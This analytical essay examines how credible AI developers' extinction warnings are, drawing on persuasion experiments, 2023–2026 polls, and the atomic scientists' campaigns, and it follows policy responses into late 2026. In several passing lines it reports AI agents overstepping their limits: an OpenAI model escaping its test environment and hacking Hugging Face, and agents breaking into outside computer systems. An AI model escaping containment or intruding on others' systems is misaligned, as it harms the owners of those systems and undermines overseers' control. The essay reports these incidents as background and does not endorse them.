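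In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview about the powers of the courts. Some read that the speaker was a respected public official, and others that he was a criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. The students' opinions moved slightly away from Napolitano's when he called for more lenient courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he called for stricter ones.

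Napolitano could be believed without having a good character because he asked for stricter courts when he had an obvious reason to want the opposite. AI developers are in a harder position because people disagree about whether they gain by warning. Evan Hubinger's warning gains credibility in the same way only among listeners who think it hurts Anthropic.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. Knowledge bias means that the speaker's background has given them a one-sided picture of the facts. Reporting bias means that the speaker knows the facts but will not state them honestly to this audience.

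Participants in one study read a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some learned about the candidate's ties to business or to the environmental movement. Others learned whether the candidate was addressing the company's supporters or environmentalists. When the speech went against what participants expected from the candidate's background or audience, it persuaded them more and they judged the candidate less biased.

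Jacob Coxon's resignation gave listeners less reason to suspect him of reporting bias, since he no longer had an employer to please. Resigning could not remove the suspicion of knowledge bias, which Ben Goertzel raised when he complained that Coxon feared AI before he worked in a lab. If Yann LeCun announced that AI might kill everyone, he would overcome both suspicions, because he has spent years saying the opposite.

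Later research outside the psychology laboratory supports the same conclusion. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the false rumour that President Obama's health law would create "death panels". A correction from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the law, was especially effective and worked on supporters of both parties.

### Hypocrisy and reform

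Climate researchers who fly a lot face a charge similar to the one against AI developers. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber ran two large online surveys, published in *Climatic Change* in 2016, in which participants read about a researcher who advised the public to use less energy. The surveys varied what participants learned about the researcher's own energy use. A large carbon footprint sharply lowered the researcher's credibility and made participants less willing to follow the advice.

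*Climate Change Communicators' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Audience's Policy Support* (2019) found that a speaker's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies the speaker recommended. Participants let the speaker's conduct influence their judgement of the policies, even though a carbon tax works equally well whoever proposes it. But speakers who had since cut their own energy use recovered most of their lost credibility.

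If audiences for AI warnings react the same way, Coxon, who has stopped doing the work, should persuade more people than colleagues who agree with him and stay. Hubinger and Samuel Marks have reasons for staying, but listeners have to hear and accept them.

The comparison is imperfect because one researcher's flights make almost no difference to the climate, whereas Coxon helped to train some of the most capable models in the world. An oil company geologist who warns about climate change would be a closer match. The geologist has contributed more to the problem than a professor who flies to conferences, but also has more to lose by speaking. Walster's result suggests that listeners would believe the geologist more because of that potential loss, while Attari's suggests that they would believe the geologist less because of the contribution to the problem. Neither experiment shows which effect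 would be stronger.

Attari and colleagues also mainly measured whether people trusted the researcher and acted on the advice. A person might ignore a frequent flyer's advice to stay at home and still believe that the planet is warming. Similarly, someone could dislike Anthropic's staff and still worry about AI as much as they do.

People may also forgive inconsistency if the speaker is open about it. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued that people dislike hypocrites because anyone who condemns a wrong implies that they don't commit it. Their participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own behaviour. But they did not hold the inconsistency against "honest hypocrites", who admitted to doing what they condemned.

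Insiders such as Hubinger and Marks, who warn while openly working for Anthropic, are honest hypocrites by this definition. If this theory is right, a company that advertises its carefulness while racing should provoke more anger than an employee who admits to taking part. Those who signed the November statement against Anthropic did focus on its "safety branding".

### Scientists who ask for something

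Coxon also suggested a temporary ban, and scientists often fear that recommending a policy will make the public trust them less. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson. In the mildest post, he reported a research finding. In three others, he described the dangers of climate change, set out the pros and cons of different policies, or called for action in general terms. In the last two, he backed a specific policy, either limiting carbon emissions from coal power stations or building more nuclear ones.

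Wilson was about as credible when he called for limits on coal as when he only reported data. His credibility fell only when he recommended nuclear power. Readers do not seem to object to advocacy itself, though they may object to particular proposals. This evidence suggests that an AI researcher can call for a slowdown without losing credibility if the public supports the idea.

Taking a party's side is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an online experiment with 4,260 Americans the following year, Floyd Zhang showed some of them news of the endorsement. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles about Covid vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Parker Thayer's claim that the alarm about AI was a campaign to help Democrats could therefore damage the warners' credibility among Republicans,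 whether or not it is true.

### Who delivers a warning about AI

Experiments on messages about AI have mostly varied the message rather than who delivers it. An exception is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps save energy, to read that it consumes huge amounts of electricity, or to read nothing. Some of the texts came from a scientist and some from a journalist.

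Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (harmful) to 100 (beneficial). Those who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The favourable text raised the average by about 20 points when it came from the scientist and 21 when it came from the journalist. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28 points when it came from the scientist and 30 when it came from the journalist. The average therefore differed by about 50 points between the two texts, but by no more than 2 between the two sources.

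Brodeur and colleagues measured about fourteen outcomes and found a significant difference between the two messengers on only one, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. Even if the messenger had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual threshold would be about even.

The messenger may still matter in other cases. Here, the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so readers had much the same reason to believe either one. Neither had built the technology, stood to profit from it or had given up anything to speak.

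The political research firm Engagious came closer to testing how audiences judge builders' warnings, though less rigorously. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, before Coxon resigned. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script as they listened. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

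In the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped dismissing warnings of future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other things between rounds. For example, the second script acknowledged that the danger resembled science fiction. The result is suggestive at best, but it is what we would expect if people who distrust the builders will still consider evidence that does not depend on them.

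Extinction is also a difficult subject for any messenger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety campaign group, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But they were looking for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician, and a reader could believe a message about extinction and still find it a poor reason to do either.

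Researchers could test builders' credibility directly and fairly cheaply by showing all readers the same warning and randomly varying one line about its source: a chief executive, an employee with shares, a former employee who gave up shares, or a professor who never worked for a lab. They could then ask separately whether readers believed the claim, thought the speaker honest, and wanted the government to act. One question about "trust" would not be enough, because people often conflate these judgements.

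### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent trusted them a lot.

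Since 73 percent gave one answer and 74 percent gave the other, at least 47 percent of Americans must have given both. So a large part of the public shares the fear that some of these leaders express but doesn't trust the leaders. Some may reason as Walster's students did, and believe an untrustworthy person who argues against their own interest. Others may have got the fear from films or news reports. And some may be afraid because they distrust the companies, since a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people they do not trust.

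The distrust existed before Coxon resigned. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025, 42 percent of people across five Western countries thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. But neither question covers everyone who warns about AI. Coxon never led an AI company, and people who distrust Altman may trust an employee who resigned.

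Politico's September poll asked more directly about motives. Of the more than 2,000 adults surveyed, 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The rest did not necessarily think the leaders were sincere, since some probably had no opinion. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 48 percent of Americans distrust AI leaders but do not call their warnings a stunt. The charge of hype seems to be much more common among commentators than among the public.

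When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Coxon and Hubinger were warning mainly about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans still worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

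Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) is an Associated Press report on a poll by the agency and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll, published on 8 October, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone could agree with that because of job losses or deepfakes without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

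Supporters of the two parties differ over the risks of AI, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

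### How much depends on the wording

Most of these figures do not measure how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone, although headlines treated them that way. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and a person can reasonably be concerned about a 1 percent chance of extinction. Politico's figure of about two-thirds includes everyone who chose "moderate".

Polls taken before Coxon resigned show how much the wording matters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a Yahoo News and YouGov poll eight months earlier found that 53 percent of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity". The share is unlikely to have halved while AI was in the news almost every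 day. More probably, some people take "destroy" to mean a ruined society with survivors, and some who would say "somewhat likely" would not say "likely".

The longest series comes from YouGov, which has asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 46 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov repeated the question on 20 November, and the figure was 43 percent. A year later, it was 36 percent in a survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* In early 2026, YouGov asked instead about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. The figure was 43 percent among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, so experience in the industry seems to have made little difference.

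| Poll | Dates and sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | November 2023, 1,989 adults | The same | 43% |
| MarketingProfs | November–December 2024, 1,110 adults | The same | 36% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, in SmarterArticles | October 2025, 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
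| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, in Landymore | September 2026, over 2,000 adults | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The question changes four times in seven rows, and the last two questions are among the easiest to agree with, so the last column is not good evidence that fear of extinction rose sharply in September 2026.

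### Did Coxon change people's minds?

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after 8 September, which lets us check whether opinion moved. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55 percent of 1,397 adults interviewed in March thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By the end of September the figure was 53 percent. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's was similar, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.7 points, so the 2-point fall could be sampling error.

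The larger change came earlier, when the share of people expecting more harm than good rose 11 points, from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Hardly anyone had heard of Coxon then. But this question is about daily life, so someone could take his warning seriously without changing their answer.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked every year whether people feel more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life. In December 2022, 38 percent were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure was 52 percent, and it stayed between 50 and 52 percent until June 2026. The rise in 2023 came while Geoffrey Hinton and the Center for AI Safety were issuing their warnings, but also while ChatGPT was spreading into schools and offices. YouGov found that concern about extinction did not rise between April and November of that year, which is evidence against the warnings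 as the cause.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does report a large change over a longer period. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. Liberals could have changed their minds at any time in those three years. Because conservatives' concern barely changed, a general reaction to the insiders' warnings does not explain the shift well on its own.

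Even a clear jump in September would not have been due to Coxon alone, because Jakub Pachocki, Hubinger and Marks all published warnings within days of his. Soon afterwards, Amodei called on America's leading AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Landymore notes that Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. More news of misbehaving AI agents also came out that month, and candidates were campaigning for the November elections.

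Americans were already inclined to listen. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from shortly before Coxon's post, 77 percent of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity rates (Fortune, 2026). People angry about their electricity bills may be more willing to believe that AI companies are reckless in other ways.

Coxon could also have had an effect that polls would not detect. If half of all adults heard about him and one in ten of those people became newly concerned as a result, the national figure would rise by five points, barely more than the margin of error on the difference between two polls of Quinnipiac's size.

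A survey that happened to be running in the days before and after 8 September would provide better evidence, because fewer other things change in so short a time. But it still couldn't separate Coxon's effect from the effects of Pachocki's essay and Hubinger's post. Interviewing the same people twice and asking which of the three they had heard about would help, although people who follow AI news closely may have been changing their minds anyway.

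Another reason for caution is that many people who say they fear extinction do not seem to treat it as urgent. In the poll Jain describes, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but ranked other issues higher. They may have felt there was nothing they could do, or they may have answered a strange question casually.

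### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

If many people dismissed the warnings because of who gave them, we would expect them to say so when asked. The research group Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction and asked them to explain their reaction. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers given by the 342 who disagreed, counting some under more than one theme.

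The most common reason, given in 36 percent of answers, was that other problems mattered more, such as climate change or nuclear war. Another 23 percent said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent said that it was not a threat yet. Nine percent said people would keep AI under control, and 9 percent mentioned its benefits. Five percent thought AI was incapable of such harm, and 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

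Rethink Priorities did not list distrust of the people who signed the statement among the themes. It did list one theme that only two people had mentioned, so it would probably have included complaints about the signers' motives if more than a handful of respondents had raised them. One respondent did write that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", but this questions the signers' judgement rather than their honesty.

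This is weaker evidence of trust than it looks. The sentence does not name its signers, so respondents who had missed the news may not have known that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among them. The respondents were also young, with an average age of 34, and came from a website that pays people to take part in studies. People also do not always know why they disagree with something. The survey mostly shows that when people judge the claim without thinking about who made it, their objections are to the claim itself. A survey that named the signers might well get different answers, particularly now that the companies are much richer.

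### Public opinion and the atomic scientists

National commercial polling was about ten years old when the atomic scientists began their campaign. Pollsters asked a lot about the bomb but much less about the people who had built it.

The public feared the bomb without prompting from the scientists. In a 1945 Gallup poll, about a quarter of Americans thought experiments with atoms would one day cause an explosion that destroyed the whole world, a danger physicists had dismissed. But Americans disagreed with the scientists on the question that mattered most to the campaign. In polls that autumn, roughly seven in ten wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb to itself, although the scientists insisted there was no lasting secret to keep.

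The fullest study is *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948), by Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart. It draws on national surveys from June and August 1946, before and after the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. About two-thirds of Americans thought there was a real danger that someone would use atomic bombs against the United States, yet only a minority said they worried about it much. Many thought the problem was the government's responsibility, or that worrying would do no good. Answers hardly changed between the two surveys, even though the tests had been front-page news around the world.

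Voters who expect AI to cause extinction but rank it below other issues closely resemble the public in 1946. People then had seen photographs of Hiroshima, so the explanation cannot just be that the danger was too abstract. People may have little reason to dwell on a danger they cannot influence.

In 1947, NORC asked 2,920 Americans to rate the standing of 90 occupations. Nuclear physicists scored 86 out of 100, not far below doctors at 93, but about half of the respondents said they did not know enough about nuclear physicists to rate them. People can also admire physicists and ignore their opinions on foreign policy. Historians have little polling on whether the public believed the scientists' warnings, or whether having built the bomb made them more or less credible.

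One early experiment used an atomic scientist as its credible source. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported giving Yale students an article about whether building an atomic submarine was feasible. Some students believed that J. Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The net share who moved towards the article's conclusion was 36 percent in the Oppenheimer group and zero in the *Pravda* group.

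Almost any American would have seemed credible next to *Pravda*, and the article was a technical forecast, not a warning. When Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again a month later, the credible sources had lost their advantage across the four topics tested. Students who had read a distrusted source now agreed with it more than they had at first, apparently because they remembered the argument better than where it came from. If warnings about AI work the same way, Coxon's shares and motives affected his persuasiveness most in the weeks when people were arguing about them.

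## What the warnings changed in law and policy

A warning can convince the public without changing the law. The atomic scientists came closest to turning their credibility into influence in 1945 and 1946, when they helped stop one bill in Congress and pass another.

### The fight for civilian control

After the bombing of Hiroshima, the War Department asked the Manhattan Project's scientists to say as little as possible in public. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) recounts that they stayed quiet for about two months. On 3 October 1945 the department released a bill to govern atomic energy, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, which gave the scientists a specific proposal to oppose.

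The May–Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under the control of a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, and serving military officers could have held these posts. May wanted to pass it quickly. His committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard only supporters, including General Groves and the government's two most senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence telegraphed their support soon afterwards.

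Many younger scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, the project's uranium works in Tennessee, were furious. They wrote to newspapers, lobbied members of Congress and demanded a proper hearing. May held one more day of hearings, at which Szilard and the Chicago physicist Herbert Anderson testified against the bill. By the end of October, people from every major project laboratory had come to Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

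The bill was also in trouble for reasons that had little to do with the scientists. Senators were quarrelling over which committee should handle atomic energy, and settled the dispute by creating a new one under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator. White House staff had warned that the bill gave the President too little control over the commission, and Truman dropped his support for it that autumn.

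In December McMahon introduced a bill of his own. It proposed a commission of five full-time civilians, appointed by the President, and gave scientists more freedom to publish basic research. Then, in February 1946, news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic project. McMahon's committee soon voted to let a board of military officers review the commission's decisions. After scientists, churches, unions and women's groups organised many protest letters, the committee limited the board to raising objections, which the President would settle if necessary. Truman signed the bill into law as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

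The scientists had won civilian control but lost on secrecy. Drueding notes that their opponents portrayed those who resisted the changes to McMahon's bill as potential spies. The May–Johnson bill's harsh penalties had helped start the revolt, yet the Act that replaced the bill allowed a death sentence for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

The scientists' work on the bomb gave them access to politicians. McMahon's committee hired the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser, and he taught the senators some nuclear physics before they wrote the law. But insider status alone cannot explain the result, because the most eminent insiders had backed the losing May–Johnson bill. Drueding counts only six people aged 35 or older among the 23 delegates at the Federation's Washington office in November 1945. These junior delegates showed that scientists disagreed. Until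 they spoke, a congressman could have concluded from Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer that everyone who understood the bomb supported the bill.

The scientists' protest probably mattered most because it delayed the bill, which gave other people time to turn against it. If May had rushed the bill through the House in October, the objections inside the White House might have come too late to help defeat it.

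### The failure of international control

According to Drueding, international control was the goal the scientists wanted most and least understood how to pursue. They got surprisingly far with it in Washington, where the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which proposed that an international agency own the dangerous plants, became the basis of American policy.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He insisted on punishing countries that broke the agreement and on letting no country veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied in June with a plan for countries to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and work out the controls later.

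Each order suited the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have been the only country with bombs while foreigners inspected Soviet mines and factories. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. At the end of 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent, and the talks were deadlocked by 1948.

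Oppenheimer thought Baruch's appointment had ruined the plan's chances. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and even the plan's original version would have put foreign managers inside a closed country. David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gives little reason to think Stalin would have accepted either version.

The scientists' credibility with Americans therefore explains less of this failure than one might expect. They could win civilian control by persuading Congress and the President, whom they could visit and whose voters they could reach. International control also required the agreement of Stalin, who had his own physicists and spies to tell him about the bomb and faced no pressure from American voters. The domestic victory may even have made matters slightly worse, because the new Act forbade the government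 to share atomic information for industrial use with any other country, including Britain, until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards.

### Why the movement faded

Historians of the movement agree more about what it achieved than about why it faded. Alice Kimball Smith, whose history covers the years to 1947, saw civilian control as its clearest success. She was writing partly about friends, since she had lived at Los Alamos with her husband, the metallurgist Cyril Smith.

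Paul Boyer was more critical, arguing in *By the bomb's early light* that the scientists' appeal to fear backfired. They had frightened people to win support for international control. When the negotiations failed, the fear remained, and Americans sought safety instead in a larger arsenal and a harder line against communism. On this view, the scientists helped prepare the public for the arms race they had been trying to prevent.

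The first half of Boyer's argument is well supported, since fear of the bomb did not produce enough support for the scientists' remedy. The second half is harder to establish. Most Americans already wanted to keep the bomb's secret in the autumn of 1945, when the scientists' campaign had barely begun. Even without that campaign, the Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe, the Berlin blockade and the Soviet test of 1949 would have frightened people into supporting more weapons.

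Boyer identified a real difficulty for builders who warn. If they convince a government that their technology is overwhelmingly powerful, the government can try either to restrain everyone or to get ahead.

Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) argues that the scientists won civilian control because they organised in public and asserted their right to be heard, according to *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of the book in Physics World. As anti-communism grew, they retreated and bargained in private for limited concessions. This seemed to work at first, but over time they gave up most of their influence on security policy.

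Drueding's account supports Wang's. In the summer of 1946, the scientists' public education committee dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that politics was the reason, but FBI files indicate that it was trying to remove possible communist influence. The movement later used internal memos to tell members to separate political opinions from scientific facts in their statements. This is good advice for any expert, and following it from the start would have served listeners better, but the scientists adopted it out of fear. By 1950 the movement had mostly shut down.

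Boyer's and Wang's explanations are compatible. A public that wanted more bombs would have been less willing to listen to warnings, and scientists who feared for their jobs would have been less willing to give them.

### How the government withdrew Oppenheimer's authority

The Atomic Energy Act also let the government exclude scientists from secret atomic work. Anyone who needed secret atomic information first had to pass an FBI investigation of their character, associations and loyalty. In 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities called Edward Condon, who had taught physics to the senators on McMahon's committee, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The House committee never proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

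Oppenheimer had chosen to work from inside the government. From 1947 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and others pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the Commission asked the committee for its opinion.

The eight members who met that October unanimously advised against a crash programme. They objected on technical grounds because nobody yet had a design that was sure to work, and the effort would use up reactor capacity needed for ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected on moral grounds. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, Conant and Cyril Smith, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called it "an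 evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

The committee's members were unusually well placed to advise Truman, because they had full access to the secrets and several had built the first atomic bomb. He overruled them anyway in January 1950, largely because the Soviet Union might build the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. The committee knew far more than he did about whether a design would work, and it was right to doubt the one then available. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one in 1951. But Truman could treat the eight members' opinions on whether the country should own such a weapon like any other citizen's.

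Oppenheimer's advice later helped end his career as an adviser. According to a New York Review of Books review of Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a former congressional staff member wrote a letter in November 1953 claiming that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The letter contained nothing new, since the authorities had known about his communist friends and relations when they cleared him in 1943 and 1947. But standards were much stricter by then, and President Eisenhower suspended his security clearance.

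By then Oppenheimer's only formal link to the Commission was a consultancy that would expire the following June. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, could have let the consultancy lapse, but he had charges drawn up, including one that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

The hearing, in April and May 1954, resembled a trial. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no security clearance, so he could not read the secret evidence and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed it. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and those of at least one of his lawyers. The government's one strong point was Oppenheimer's admission that he had lied to a security officer in 1943 about an attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviet Union. Asked why, he said, "I was an idiot." Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood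 better and trusted more.

The three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consultancy ran out. Henry Smyth, who had written the Army's public history of the bomb, dissented. The majority cited Oppenheimer's character and associations and said that it did not hold his advice on the hydrogen bomb against him. The Commission already knew most of the other facts in 1947, so it is hard to believe that the advice played no part. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in 2022 the US Energy Secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

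The hearing did not weaken Oppenheimer's case against the hydrogen bomb, but he lost the right to read new classified reports and attend classified meetings. Officials with questions about nuclear weapons then had little reason to ask him, because he could not know the current facts. His authority depended on access the government had given him, so the government could also take that authority away.

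Keeping that access also required compromises. The review describes Oppenheimer as enjoying power and taking care not to endanger it. He declined to defend other scientists whose loyalty came under attack, and he told security officials which physicists might be communists. Official advisers may have to stay silent on many subjects to keep their influence on one. Scientists who campaigned from outside the government had less access to protect, but they also knew less each year.

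AI researchers mostly get their access from companies, which can easily withdraw it. OpenAI did so when it dismissed three of its safety researchers. Companies can also bring in critics. The week Jacob Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's AI standards centre, warned that AI could soon cause an irreversible loss of control. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its non-profit foundation.

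### What followed the warnings of September 2026

Several developments in law and policy came in the weeks after Coxon resigned on 8 September. Politicians were responding to his warning, but also to AI agents that had been breaking into other organisations' computers all summer, so his warning may not account for all of them. The table shows the position at the beginning of December.

| Event | Status | Did insiders' warnings cause it? |
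|---|---|---|
| Company leaders call for a slowdown | Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators; no binding agreement between companies | Perhaps in part; Dario Amodei gave other reasons |
| The Pentagon rejects the extinction warning | No known change of position | Yes, as a reply to Coxon, but it changed no policy |
| President Trump opposes slowing down | A voluntary accord, with no new legal duties | His remarks, yes; the accord was mostly a response to incidents |
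| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced but not passed | Its sponsor already wanted limits on AI |
| Lawsuit to freeze frontier AI | Filed on 12 November; no ruling reported | It uses executives' warnings as evidence |

Within five days of Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive also called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, but believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

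Amodei did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason, and he had already said at Davos in January that AI was moving too fast. Coxon may still have affected the timing, since a chief executive whose staff are publicly warning that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to say what he plans to do about it. The influence of other employees is easier to trace, because his phrase "pacing the frontier" echoes the open letter that staff across the industry had signed in July.

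Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Elon Musk agreed as well. Altman was responding directly to Amodei, who, unlike Coxon, could offer a rival company's promise to do the same.

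The outside evaluators resemble Oppenheimer's committee in one respect, since they see only what the company lets them see for as long as it lets them stay. Amodei seems to recognise this. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require such evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", so his slowdown is much milder than the temporary ban Coxon had suggested.

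Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry's leaders write the rules. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that we should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". People should listen to those who know more about a danger, but that knowledge does not give anyone the right to decide how everyone else must respond. Critics had made a similar objection to the atomic scientists.

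Insiders' warnings had less effect when they stayed inside the organization. In late September *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The employees who raised the warnings had better access than any journalist but, like the scientists who signed Szilard's petition, could not make their superiors act.

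### The Pentagon and the President

The Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, answered Coxon at a conference in Washington two days after the resignation. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he called the message a "doom loop" and said the free market, cooperation between companies and engagement with government could reduce the harm. Michael is qualified to give a view of how institutions would respond, but he did not address the researchers' claim that they cannot reliably control their models.

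He was also speaking for a department that was fighting Anthropic in court over limits on the military use of its models. The department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 25 September. The dispute began long before Coxon resigned, so the ruling is not evidence of punishment for his warning.

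President Trump dismissed the fear of extinction on the same day Michael did. Stanciuc reports that three days later Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. He did not dispute that AI is powerful but, as we would expect from Boyer's argument, treated its power as a reason to stay ahead of China.

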